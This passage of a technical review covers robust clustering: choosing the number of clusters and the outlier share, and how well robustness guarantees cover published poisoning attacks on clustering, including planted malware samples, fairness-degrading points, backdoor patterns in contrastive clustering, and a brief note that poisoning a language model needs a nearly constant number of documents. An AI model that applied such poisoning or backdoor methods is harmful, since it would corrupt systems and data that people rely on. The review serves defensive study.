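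The trimmed cost doesn't reveal these mistakes. It falls with every extra centre or discarded point, so the clustering that loses the small group has a lower cost (830) than the correct one (1,335). Three settings have almost the same cost but classify the points differently. With k = 2 and z = 6, the small group and the pair are both treated as outliers. With k = 3 and z = 2, only the pair is treated as outliers. With k = 4 and z = 0, the pair is a cluster of its own.

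### When is a group of outliers a cluster?

In *Some issues in robust clustering*, Hennig (2023) argues that the data alone cannot determine whether a group of points is a legitimate cluster or a set of outliers, and knows of no formal definition that distinguishes the two. A minimum cluster size would separate them, but someone has to choose it. Treating every group in a low-density region as outliers would exclude real clusters that are widely spread. Requiring outliers to lie farther from the clusters than the clusters lie from one another is also awkward, because users normally regard wide separation as a sign of a good cluster.

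A high breakdown point is not always desirable, because a method that ignores any distant group with less than 10 per cent of the data also ignores a real cluster with 5 per cent.

Whether a small group of points should be a cluster or be trimmed can depend on the user's purpose. García-Escudero and colleagues clustered 200 old Swiss bank notes, half of them forged, on six measurements of each note, with k = 2 and 8 per cent (16 notes) trimmed. One cluster contained most of the genuine notes and the other most of the forgeries. The trimmed notes included 15 forgeries whose pattern clearly differed from the rest. Someone tracing the forgers would want those 15 as a third cluster, while someone who only wants to describe the main types of note could leave them out.

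Hennig also points out that no method with a fixed k can be robust on data where k is wrong. For instance, in the earlier example of four evenly spaced groups with k = 3, a single added point decides which two groups merge. Moving the groups farther apart doesn't help, because the penalty for every possible merger grows at the same rate. Trimming doesn't help either, because the added point can lie inside a real group, where it doesn't look like an outlier.

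García-Escudero and colleagues accept small clusters of outliers in some applications. They are mainly concerned with how outliers affect the labels of the other points. In the example with the pair at 500, one could defend calling the pair a cluster, but merging two real groups to make room for it is still a mistake.

Adding a centre avoids that merger, as the setting k = 4 and z = 0 shows. Hennig therefore considers ordinary methods valid competitors to trimming if they include a rule for adding clusters. One such rule is the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), which scores a mixture model on how well it fits the data, with a penalty for each extra parameter. When BIC chooses k, reasonably well-separated clusters can withstand a large percentage of added outliers without dissolving.

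Hennig objects that users may read meaning into the extra clusters. Coretto and Hennig (2014), in *Robust improper maximum likelihood*, give an example with 170 districts of Dortmund, Germany. A normal mixture with four components used one for a single extreme district and two for moderate outliers, and put more than 120 districts in the last. The fit therefore reveals almost no structure among ordinary districts. Labelling the outliers as noise would let the clusters describe the rest.

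BIC can also add clusters when there are no outliers. Real clusters are never exactly normal, and with enough data several normal components fit one cluster better than a single component does. *An adequacy approach for deciding the number of clusters* (Hennig and Coretto, 2020) shows a dataset with three clearly visible heavy-tailed groups for which BIC chose six components. A noise component caught some of the outliers, but BIC still chose six.

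### Reading k and z from curves

TCLUST extends trimmed k-means to groups of different shapes. The user chooses the number of clusters, k, and the share of points to discard, with the help of a graph from the software. The graph plots the trimmed log-likelihood, a measure of how well the clusters fit the points they keep, against the share of discarded points, with one curve for each k. The manual by Todorov, García Escudero and colleagues (2026), *Robust Trimmed Clustering*, recommends a k for which the curve for k + 1 is not clearly higher over almost the whole range. The user then trims up to the point where the curve for that k stops rising quickly.

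The cost table can be read the same way, except that a lower cost means a better fit. The row for k = 3 drops steeply until z = 2, and the row for k = 2 until z = 6. The row for k = 4 has no steep drop. Each row thus suggests its own z, and the choice between rows depends on what the user counts as a clear improvement.

One of the manual's examples has 270 points in two groups and another 30 widely scattered. Todorov and colleagues read k = 2 and 8 per cent trimming from the curves. That is close to the 10 per cent of points that are scattered, some of which may well fall inside the groups. For the bank notes they choose 10 per cent, whereas García-Escudero and colleagues used 8. A second graph shows the weight of the smallest cluster for each setting, because a very small weight often indicates a spurious cluster.

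In their 2017 paper, Coretto and Hennig describe two 20-dimensional datasets, which they chose to be difficult for most clustering methods, on which the curves did not work well. The first had 500 points, of which 37 per cent were noise and the rest formed five groups. The curves gave no clear indication. Even with 33 per cent trimming, the average noise share in data of this type, TCLUST mislabelled 49 per cent of the points and found none of the groups. The second had 100 points, of which two were outliers and the rest formed two groups. The curves suggested trimming 6 per cent, which led to an error of 15 per cent. Trimming the correct 2 per cent only reduced the error to 11 per cent, because TCLUST misjudged the shape of one group.

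### Matching the tails

Gallegos and Ritter suggest choosing z by a goodness-of-fit test when k is known. The user runs the method with several values of z and measures how far each retained sample lies from its centre, relative to the estimated spread. If the groups are normally distributed, 5 per cent of these distances should exceed a known threshold, 1 per cent a higher one, and so on. The best z is the one whose retained samples match these percentages most closely. Too many large distances mean outliers remain, and too few mean the method has cut off the tails of real groups.

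They tested the rule on 16 groups of 100 samples in eight dimensions, with 176 outliers (9.9 per cent of the data) arranged in shells around the groups. The results below are for the version with the widest separation and the more distant shells.

| Share discarded | Retained samples beyond the 5% threshold | Beyond the 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.6% | 8.5% |
| 5% | 7.6% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 4.6% | 0.4% |
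| 15% | 1.1% | 0% |

Discarding 10 per cent gives the best match. Across all their settings, Gallegos and Ritter found that the rule slightly underestimates the number of outliers. They recommend their clustering method for well-scattered outliers, but not for outliers concentrated near one or a few points.

### Tuning a noise component

Methods with a noise component need a noise density δ instead of z. Points where the clusters' density is well below δ become noise, so a higher δ usually means more noise. Coretto and Hennig's method OTRIMLE tries many values of δ and chooses the one that minimises

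D(δ) + βπ₀(δ),

where π₀ is the estimated share of noise. D compares the distances within each cluster with those expected for normal data, takes the largest gap between the two distributions, and averages these gaps over the clusters. With β = 0, the method makes the clusters look as normal as possible. With β = 1/3, it tolerates less normal clusters if this reduces the noise. The user also sets an upper limit on the noise, and a limit below the true share forces outliers into the clusters.

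OTRIMLE mislabelled 8.8 per cent of the points in the first difficult dataset and none in the second. The 2014 paper compares it with TCLUST on 24 types of data, with 1,000 datasets of each type. The table gives the average percentage of misclassified points for four of these types. "Tuned" TCLUST sets its trimming share by the same criterion with β = 0.

| Data | TCLUST, 10% trimmed | TCLUST, tuned | OTRIMLE, β = 0 | OTRIMLE, β = 1/3 |
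|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 groups, widespread noise, 20 dimensions | 0.7 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 3 groups, a few extreme outliers, 20 dimensions | 21.4 | 27.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 heavy-tailed groups, 2 dimensions | 0.8 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| 5 normal groups, no noise, 2 dimensions | 14.4 | 13.3 | 4.5 | 4.4 |

Coretto and Hennig conclude that OTRIMLE performed best overall, although every method was best on at least one type of data. When the true noise share was close to 10 per cent, tuning TCLUST made little difference. On the heavy-tailed groups, OTRIMLE with β = 0 classified too many tail points as noise. All the methods were given the correct k, so the comparison doesn't show how well an analyst would do without it.

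### Choosing both at once

García-Escudero and colleagues think a method cannot and should not determine the number of clusters k, the share of outliers and the permitted differences in spread all on its own. For instance, if clusters may differ greatly in spread, three compact groups surrounded by scattered noise can equally well be treated as four clusters, one of them very wide. They suggest that the user should know at least one of the three quantities and let the method propose a short list of clusterings.

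Hennig and Coretto express the user's judgement as a number p₀, the minimum drop in the noise proportion π₀ that justifies adding a cluster. For each number of clusters k, their procedure fits OTRIMLE, generates artificial datasets from the fitted model and clusters them too. A fit is adequate if the clusters in the real data are about as symmetric and single-peaked as those in the artificial data. The procedure chooses the adequate fit with the lowest k + π₀/p₀.

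In the example with the planted pair, suppose that all three readings of the data are adequate. Their scores are then:

| p₀ | 2 clusters, 6 noise points | 3 clusters, 2 noise points | 4 clusters, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.5 | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| 5% | 4.6 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 3.4 | 4.0 |

The default of 5 per cent gives the intended answer, but 2 per cent turns the planted pair into a cluster and 10 per cent turns the small real group into noise. In Hennig and Coretto's simulations, however, 2 and 5 per cent rarely led to different results. The procedure almost always found the right clustering on three well-separated normal groups in ten dimensions, but Hennig and Coretto say they selected situations in which it works well. On many other datasets they tried, the methods differed little, and on some a competitor did better or no method worked.

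### Can an adversary exploit these rules?

None of these tests used an adversary who knew the rule. The closest results are worst-case proofs about rules for choosing k. García-Escudero and colleagues report that, when BIC chooses k, an adversary can make a normal mixture lose real clusters only by adding points that bridge the gaps between them.

Another popular rule, the average silhouette width, fails much more easily. A sample's silhouette is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The rule chooses the k with the highest average silhouette. In the example without the planted pair, the three real groups give the highest average, 0.85. With the pair planted at 500, giving the pair and each real group its own cluster scores 0.86, but putting all 44 real samples in one cluster and the pair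 in another scores 0.93, so the rule chooses k = 2 and merges the three real groups.

An adversary who knows p₀ can also exploit it. Suppose there are 1,000 real samples, p₀ is 5 per cent and every fit under consideration is adequate. If the adversary adds a compact group of 53 points, that group makes up just over 5 per cent of the data, so the procedure reports it as a false cluster alongside the real ones.

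Replacement can do more damage with fewer points. If the smallest real cluster has 60 of the 1,000 samples, the adversary can move 11 of them into the middle of other clusters. The remaining 49 fall below the 5 per cent threshold, so the procedure tends to classify them as noise. Without the threshold, an adversary would need about 30 replacements to make a cluster of that size indistinguishable from a false one.

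## Do the guarantees cover the attacks that have been tried?

Most experimental attacks on clustering have targeted ordinary methods with no robustness guarantee. According to the literature review in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025), experiments have found most unsupervised models vulnerable to some form of poisoning. We can check whether a robust method's theorem would have covered the same attack, although these experiments don't test the theorems directly.

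### Planted malware and digits

In *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?*, Biggio, Pillai and colleagues (2013) attacked single linkage, which many security tools use. The attacker knew the data, the features, the algorithm and its settings, and could add samples within the range of the real ones. After each addition, the method used whichever number of clusters kept the result closest to the clustering of the clean data, so the experiment favoured the defender.

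On 475 malware samples, described by six features of their network traffic, single linkage found about nine clusters before the attack. With 25 planted samples, 5 per cent of the total, it found 20 to 25. On 990 images of the digits 0, 1 and 6, planting two images, or 0.2 per cent, raised the number of clusters from three to the permitted maximum of 100, though nearly all of them still contained only one digit. A planted image between two groups links them, and single linkage can then separate them only at a distance threshold that also breaks up the groups. Random points had no effect on either dataset, because each became its own cluster.

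Biggio and colleagues also tried to hide samples without disturbing the rest of the clustering. They altered 100 images of the digit 3, and single linkage grouped them with the 6s once each image could move a distance of 3 to 4. The altered images still looked much like a 3. When the images could move farther, some separated from the 6s again because the altered images no longer connected them to that cluster.

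Biggio, Rieck and colleagues (2014), in *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering*, attacked Malheur, an open-source tool that groups malware by its behaviour. They ran the tool in a simplified configuration with single linkage. The attacker again knew everything, and the planted samples had to remain working malware. On the tool's own data, 2 per cent planted samples reduced 40 clusters to five, and 5 per cent left only one.

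On 329 newer malware samples, the attack stalled before merging everything. Its final damage score was 250. This score is the square root of the number of ordered pairs that moved from the same cluster to different clusters or the reverse, so about 58 per cent of all pairs had changed.

### Moving real samples

Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra (2019), in *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms*, let the attacker alter one existing sample, which then had to pass an outlier test. The attacker could see the data and run the clustering method but did not know how the method worked. The targets were k-means and Ward's method, which repeatedly merges the two clusters that raise the k-means cost least when combined. The last column includes the altered sample.

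| Data, in two clusters | Method | Samples | Samples that changed cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit images, 1 and 4 | Ward | 363 | 24 |
| Small digit images, 8 and 9 | Ward | 354 | 21 |
| Larger digit images, 1 and 4 | Ward | 400 | 11 |
| Larger digit images, 2 and 3 | Ward | 400 | 2 |
| Wheat kernels | k-means | 140 | 2 |
| Hand postures | k-means | 400 | 5 |

K-means changed little because removing one sample from a group of 209, as in the hand-posture data, moves the group's centre by only 1/208 of the sample's distance from that centre. Only samples very close to the boundary between groups can then switch groups.

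*A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering* (Cinà, Torcinovich and Pelillo, 2020) describes an attacker who can alter many samples, each by a limited amount per feature. In a test on 800 images of boots and 800 of shirts, the attacker altered between 1 and 60 per cent of the boots. As the changes grew, the results of k-means, Ward's method and a spectral method agreed less and less with the clean clustering, though k-means did better than the spectral method. The attack needed only 110 runs of the target method, and it also worked when the attacker designed it on a different sample from the same source. On newsgroup posts, running k-means 20 times and keeping the result with the highest silhouette score did not stop the attack.

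*Sonic* (Villani, Lazzaro and colleagues, 2024) sped up such attacks by designing them against a fast approximation of the target algorithm. Its main target was HDBSCAN, which groups samples in dense regions and treats isolated ones as noise. The attacker knew the data and the algorithm, and altered up to 20 per cent of the samples. The table shows how well the clustering of 4,000 images of the digits 0 and 4 after the attack agreed with the clustering of the clean data, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

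| Method | 1% of images altered, by up to 0.2 per pixel | 10% altered, by up to 0.5 per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| HDBSCAN | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| DBSCAN, a simpler density method | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Single linkage | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Average linkage | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Complete linkage | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Ward | 1.00 | 0.69 |

Single linkage and the density methods can join two groups through a thin chain of samples, so a few altered images badly damage the clustering. Villani and colleagues did not test k-means.

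### Making a clustering less fair

In *Fairness Degrading Adversarial Attacks Against Clustering Algorithms*, Chhabra, Singla and Mohapatra (2021) planted points to change who ends up in which cluster. They measured fairness by balance, which compares each demographic group's share of every cluster with its share of the whole dataset and takes the worst case. Balance is 1 if all the shares match and 0 if any cluster has nobody from one of the groups.

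The attacker knew the data, the fairness measure and the clustering method, which was k-median with centres chosen from the samples. The three datasets held bank customers, credit-card holders and census records, and k ranged from 2 to 4. Balance was already zero in two of the nine cases, and Chhabra and colleagues reduced it to zero in the other seven. The added points amounted to between 0.22 and 6 per cent of the original data. For the bank data with k = 2, adding about 100 points to the original 45,211 reduced balance from 0.30 to zero.

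A cluster with a single person in it is enough to make balance zero, so the result doesn't show how many people the attack moved to a different cluster.

### Were the attacks small enough?

The table compares each attack with an upper limit on the fraction of corrupted points that any method can tolerate. For k clusters of equal size, the best case for the defender, this limit is 1/(k + 1) for added points and 1/(2k) for altered ones.

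| Attack | Clusters | Share touched | Limit for equal clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biggio and colleagues, 2013, digits | 3 | 1% added | 25% |
| Biggio and colleagues, 2013, malware | about 9 | 5% added | 10% |
| Biggio and colleagues, 2014, Malheur data | 40 | 2–5% added | 2.4% |
| Chhabra and colleagues, 2019 | 2 | one sample, 0.25–0.7% | 25% |
| Cinà and colleagues, clothing | 2 | 0.5–30% altered | 25% |
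| Villani and colleagues, digits | 2 | 1–20% altered | 25% |
| Chhabra and colleagues, 2021 | 2–4 | 0.22–6% added | 20–33% |

The 5 per cent attack on Malheur exceeds the limit, so no method could have guaranteed recovering all 40 clusters. Malware families differ in size, which lowers the limit, so even 2 per cent may have been too much. In the 2013 malware data, 25 planted samples reach the limit if the smallest cluster has 25 samples or fewer.

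Most of the other attacks altered far fewer samples than the limit for equal clusters. The strongest attacks on the clothing images exceeded that limit. However, the limit is derived for an attacker who can place points anywhere, while these attacks could move the images only a limited distance.

### Were the clusters far enough apart?

A guarantee may not apply even when an attack corrupts only a few samples. The simple proof for trimmed k-means requires D² > 2W₀, where D is the gap between groups and W₀ is the k-means cost of the real data around the true group means. In the 2013 digit data, each image has 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1, so D² cannot exceed 784, and W₀, summed over all 990 images, would have to be below 392. A pixel would typically have to differ from its group's average by no more than about 6 of 255 grey levels, but handwriting varies far more than that.

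A weaker condition is enough when the attacker plants only ten images. If those images had a centre to themselves, the three digits would have to share the other two. At least 160 images from each of two digits would then be assigned to the same centre, and their squared distances from it would add up to at least 80D². For this to be too large for the best clustering, any two images of different digits must be about 3.5 times as far apart as a typical image is from its group's average. Raw images of handwriting are unlikely to meet even this weaker condition.

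The theorem of Jana and colleagues on correct labels has the same difficulty. For two equal groups of such images, and with the unspecified constant set to 1, the centres must be at least 79σ apart. They can be at most 28 apart, so σ would have to be below 0.35. Differences in overall brightness of about 3 of 255 grey levels would be enough to bring σ up to that value. A method may still work when its theorem doesn't apply, but only experiments can show that it does.

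### Guarantees that apply but promise little

The guarantee on trimmed cost does not require the clusters to be well separated, so it covers any attack that corrupts at most z samples. Against the one-sample attack with z = 1, it bounds the total cost of all but two of the real samples. But the samples that changed cluster were about equally far from both centres. Switching their labels hardly changes the cost, so even an optimal solution to the trimmed problem could label them either way.

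Breakdown guarantees add nothing against attackers who only alter samples slightly, because such changes cannot move the centres of ordinary k-means arbitrarily far either.

Even ordinary k-means has a useful guarantee for such small changes. If the attacker moves a share ε of the samples by at most t each, then by the Wasserstein bound, the root-mean-square distance from the original samples to the new centres is at most 2t√ε above the lowest possible.

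The weaker attack on the digits 0 and 4 can change each of the 784 pixels by up to 0.2, so it can move an image by up to 5.6 in Euclidean distance. With 1 per cent of the images altered, the bound is 1.1. For the stronger attack, the bound is 8.9, which is of little use because a plain grey image is within 14 of every possible image.

None of the three kinds of guarantee covers the fairness attack. A clustering with a low objective value can still have a balance of zero, as two of the clean census clusterings did.

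### Learned features and filtered training data

Newer methods learn the features as well as the clusters. Contrastive clustering, for example, trains a neural network to give two distorted copies of an image similar features and the same cluster. Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering*, added small visible patterns to 5 to 20 per cent of the training images. The network then grouped most ordinary images about as well as before but misgrouped images with a pattern. The table shows its accuracy on images with a pattern when the attacker had altered 10 per cent of the training images.

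| Dataset | Classes | Trained on clean data | Trained on altered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10 | 10 | 89.0% | 73.3% |
| ImageNet-Dogs | 15 | 36.5% | 10.1% |
| STL-10 | 10 | 74.5% | 10.4% |

Accuracy on unmarked dog images also fell, from 36.6 to 25.1 per cent, so a careful user might have noticed that attack. In these tests the experimenters used the true labels to give each class its own pattern. When they marked only one class of ImageNet-10, accuracy on marked images was 80.5 per cent.

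The clustering theorems assume that the adversary does not change the inliers. Here the altered images influence the network that computes every image's features, so the inliers move too, and applying a robust clustering method to these features would not restore the guarantee. Bounds on excess distortion don't help either, because they assume that new data come from the real distribution, and this attacker also marks the new images. *VLM4Cluster* (2026) leaves the training data clean and slightly alters the test images, which the bounds also don't cover. After this attack, methods that also use language were generally more accurate than those that don't, but they did not consistently lose a smaller proportion of their accuracy.

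Clustering can also help clean or select training data for other models. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026) tests k-means as a filter for poisoned recordings. As the number of clusters increased from 12 to 10,000, the filter removed less of the poisoned data but also less of the good data. The user has to choose the number of clusters without knowing which recordings are poisoned.

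*Toward Trustworthy AI* (2026) studies attacks on the selection of a small representative subset of a dataset. On artificial data with clear clusters, the attack reduced the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on the subset from 100 to 82 per cent, and a robust selection method restored it to 100. On real film ratings, the attack did little harm and the robust method gave almost no benefit.

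*On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (Karlsen and Eilertsen, 2025) cites a finding that poisoning a language model takes a nearly constant number of documents, however large the training set. A guarantee stated as a fraction of the data does not capture this.

### Attacks designed for a robust method

A clustering method can look safe because the attack targeted a different one. On about 2,300 newsgroup posts, Villani and colleagues' attack on HDBSCAN left Ward's method with an agreement of 0.93. A slower attack that used Ward's method reduced this to 0.58 under the same limits on what the attacker could change.

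Papers on trimming, seeding and label recovery have mostly tested their methods on random outliers, samples from other classes, or hand-placed groups of outliers. Hennig came closer to a deliberate attack when he added distant outliers until a mixture model with a fixed noise density failed. But none of these tests involved a search for the outlier placement that would most harm the robust method.

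Zheng and Li (2025), in *Bilevel Models for Adversarial Learning and A Case Study*, designed attacks against convex clustering with squared distances, not the robust version by Liu and colleagues. The method they attacked has a proved guarantee, which covers small movements of any number of samples. For two groups of equal size and equal weights on all pairs, a suitable λ recovers both groups if the distance between their means is more than twice the largest distance within either group.

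For example, suppose 50 samples lie at 0 and 50 at 10. With half the squared distance as the loss and λ = 1/15, the labels stay the same as long as every sample moves by less than 1.67. In Zheng and Li's experiments, moderate changes to the data left the clustering intact, as the theorem suggests. Larger changes altered the labels in steps. The theorem does not cover an adversary who plants a few points far away.
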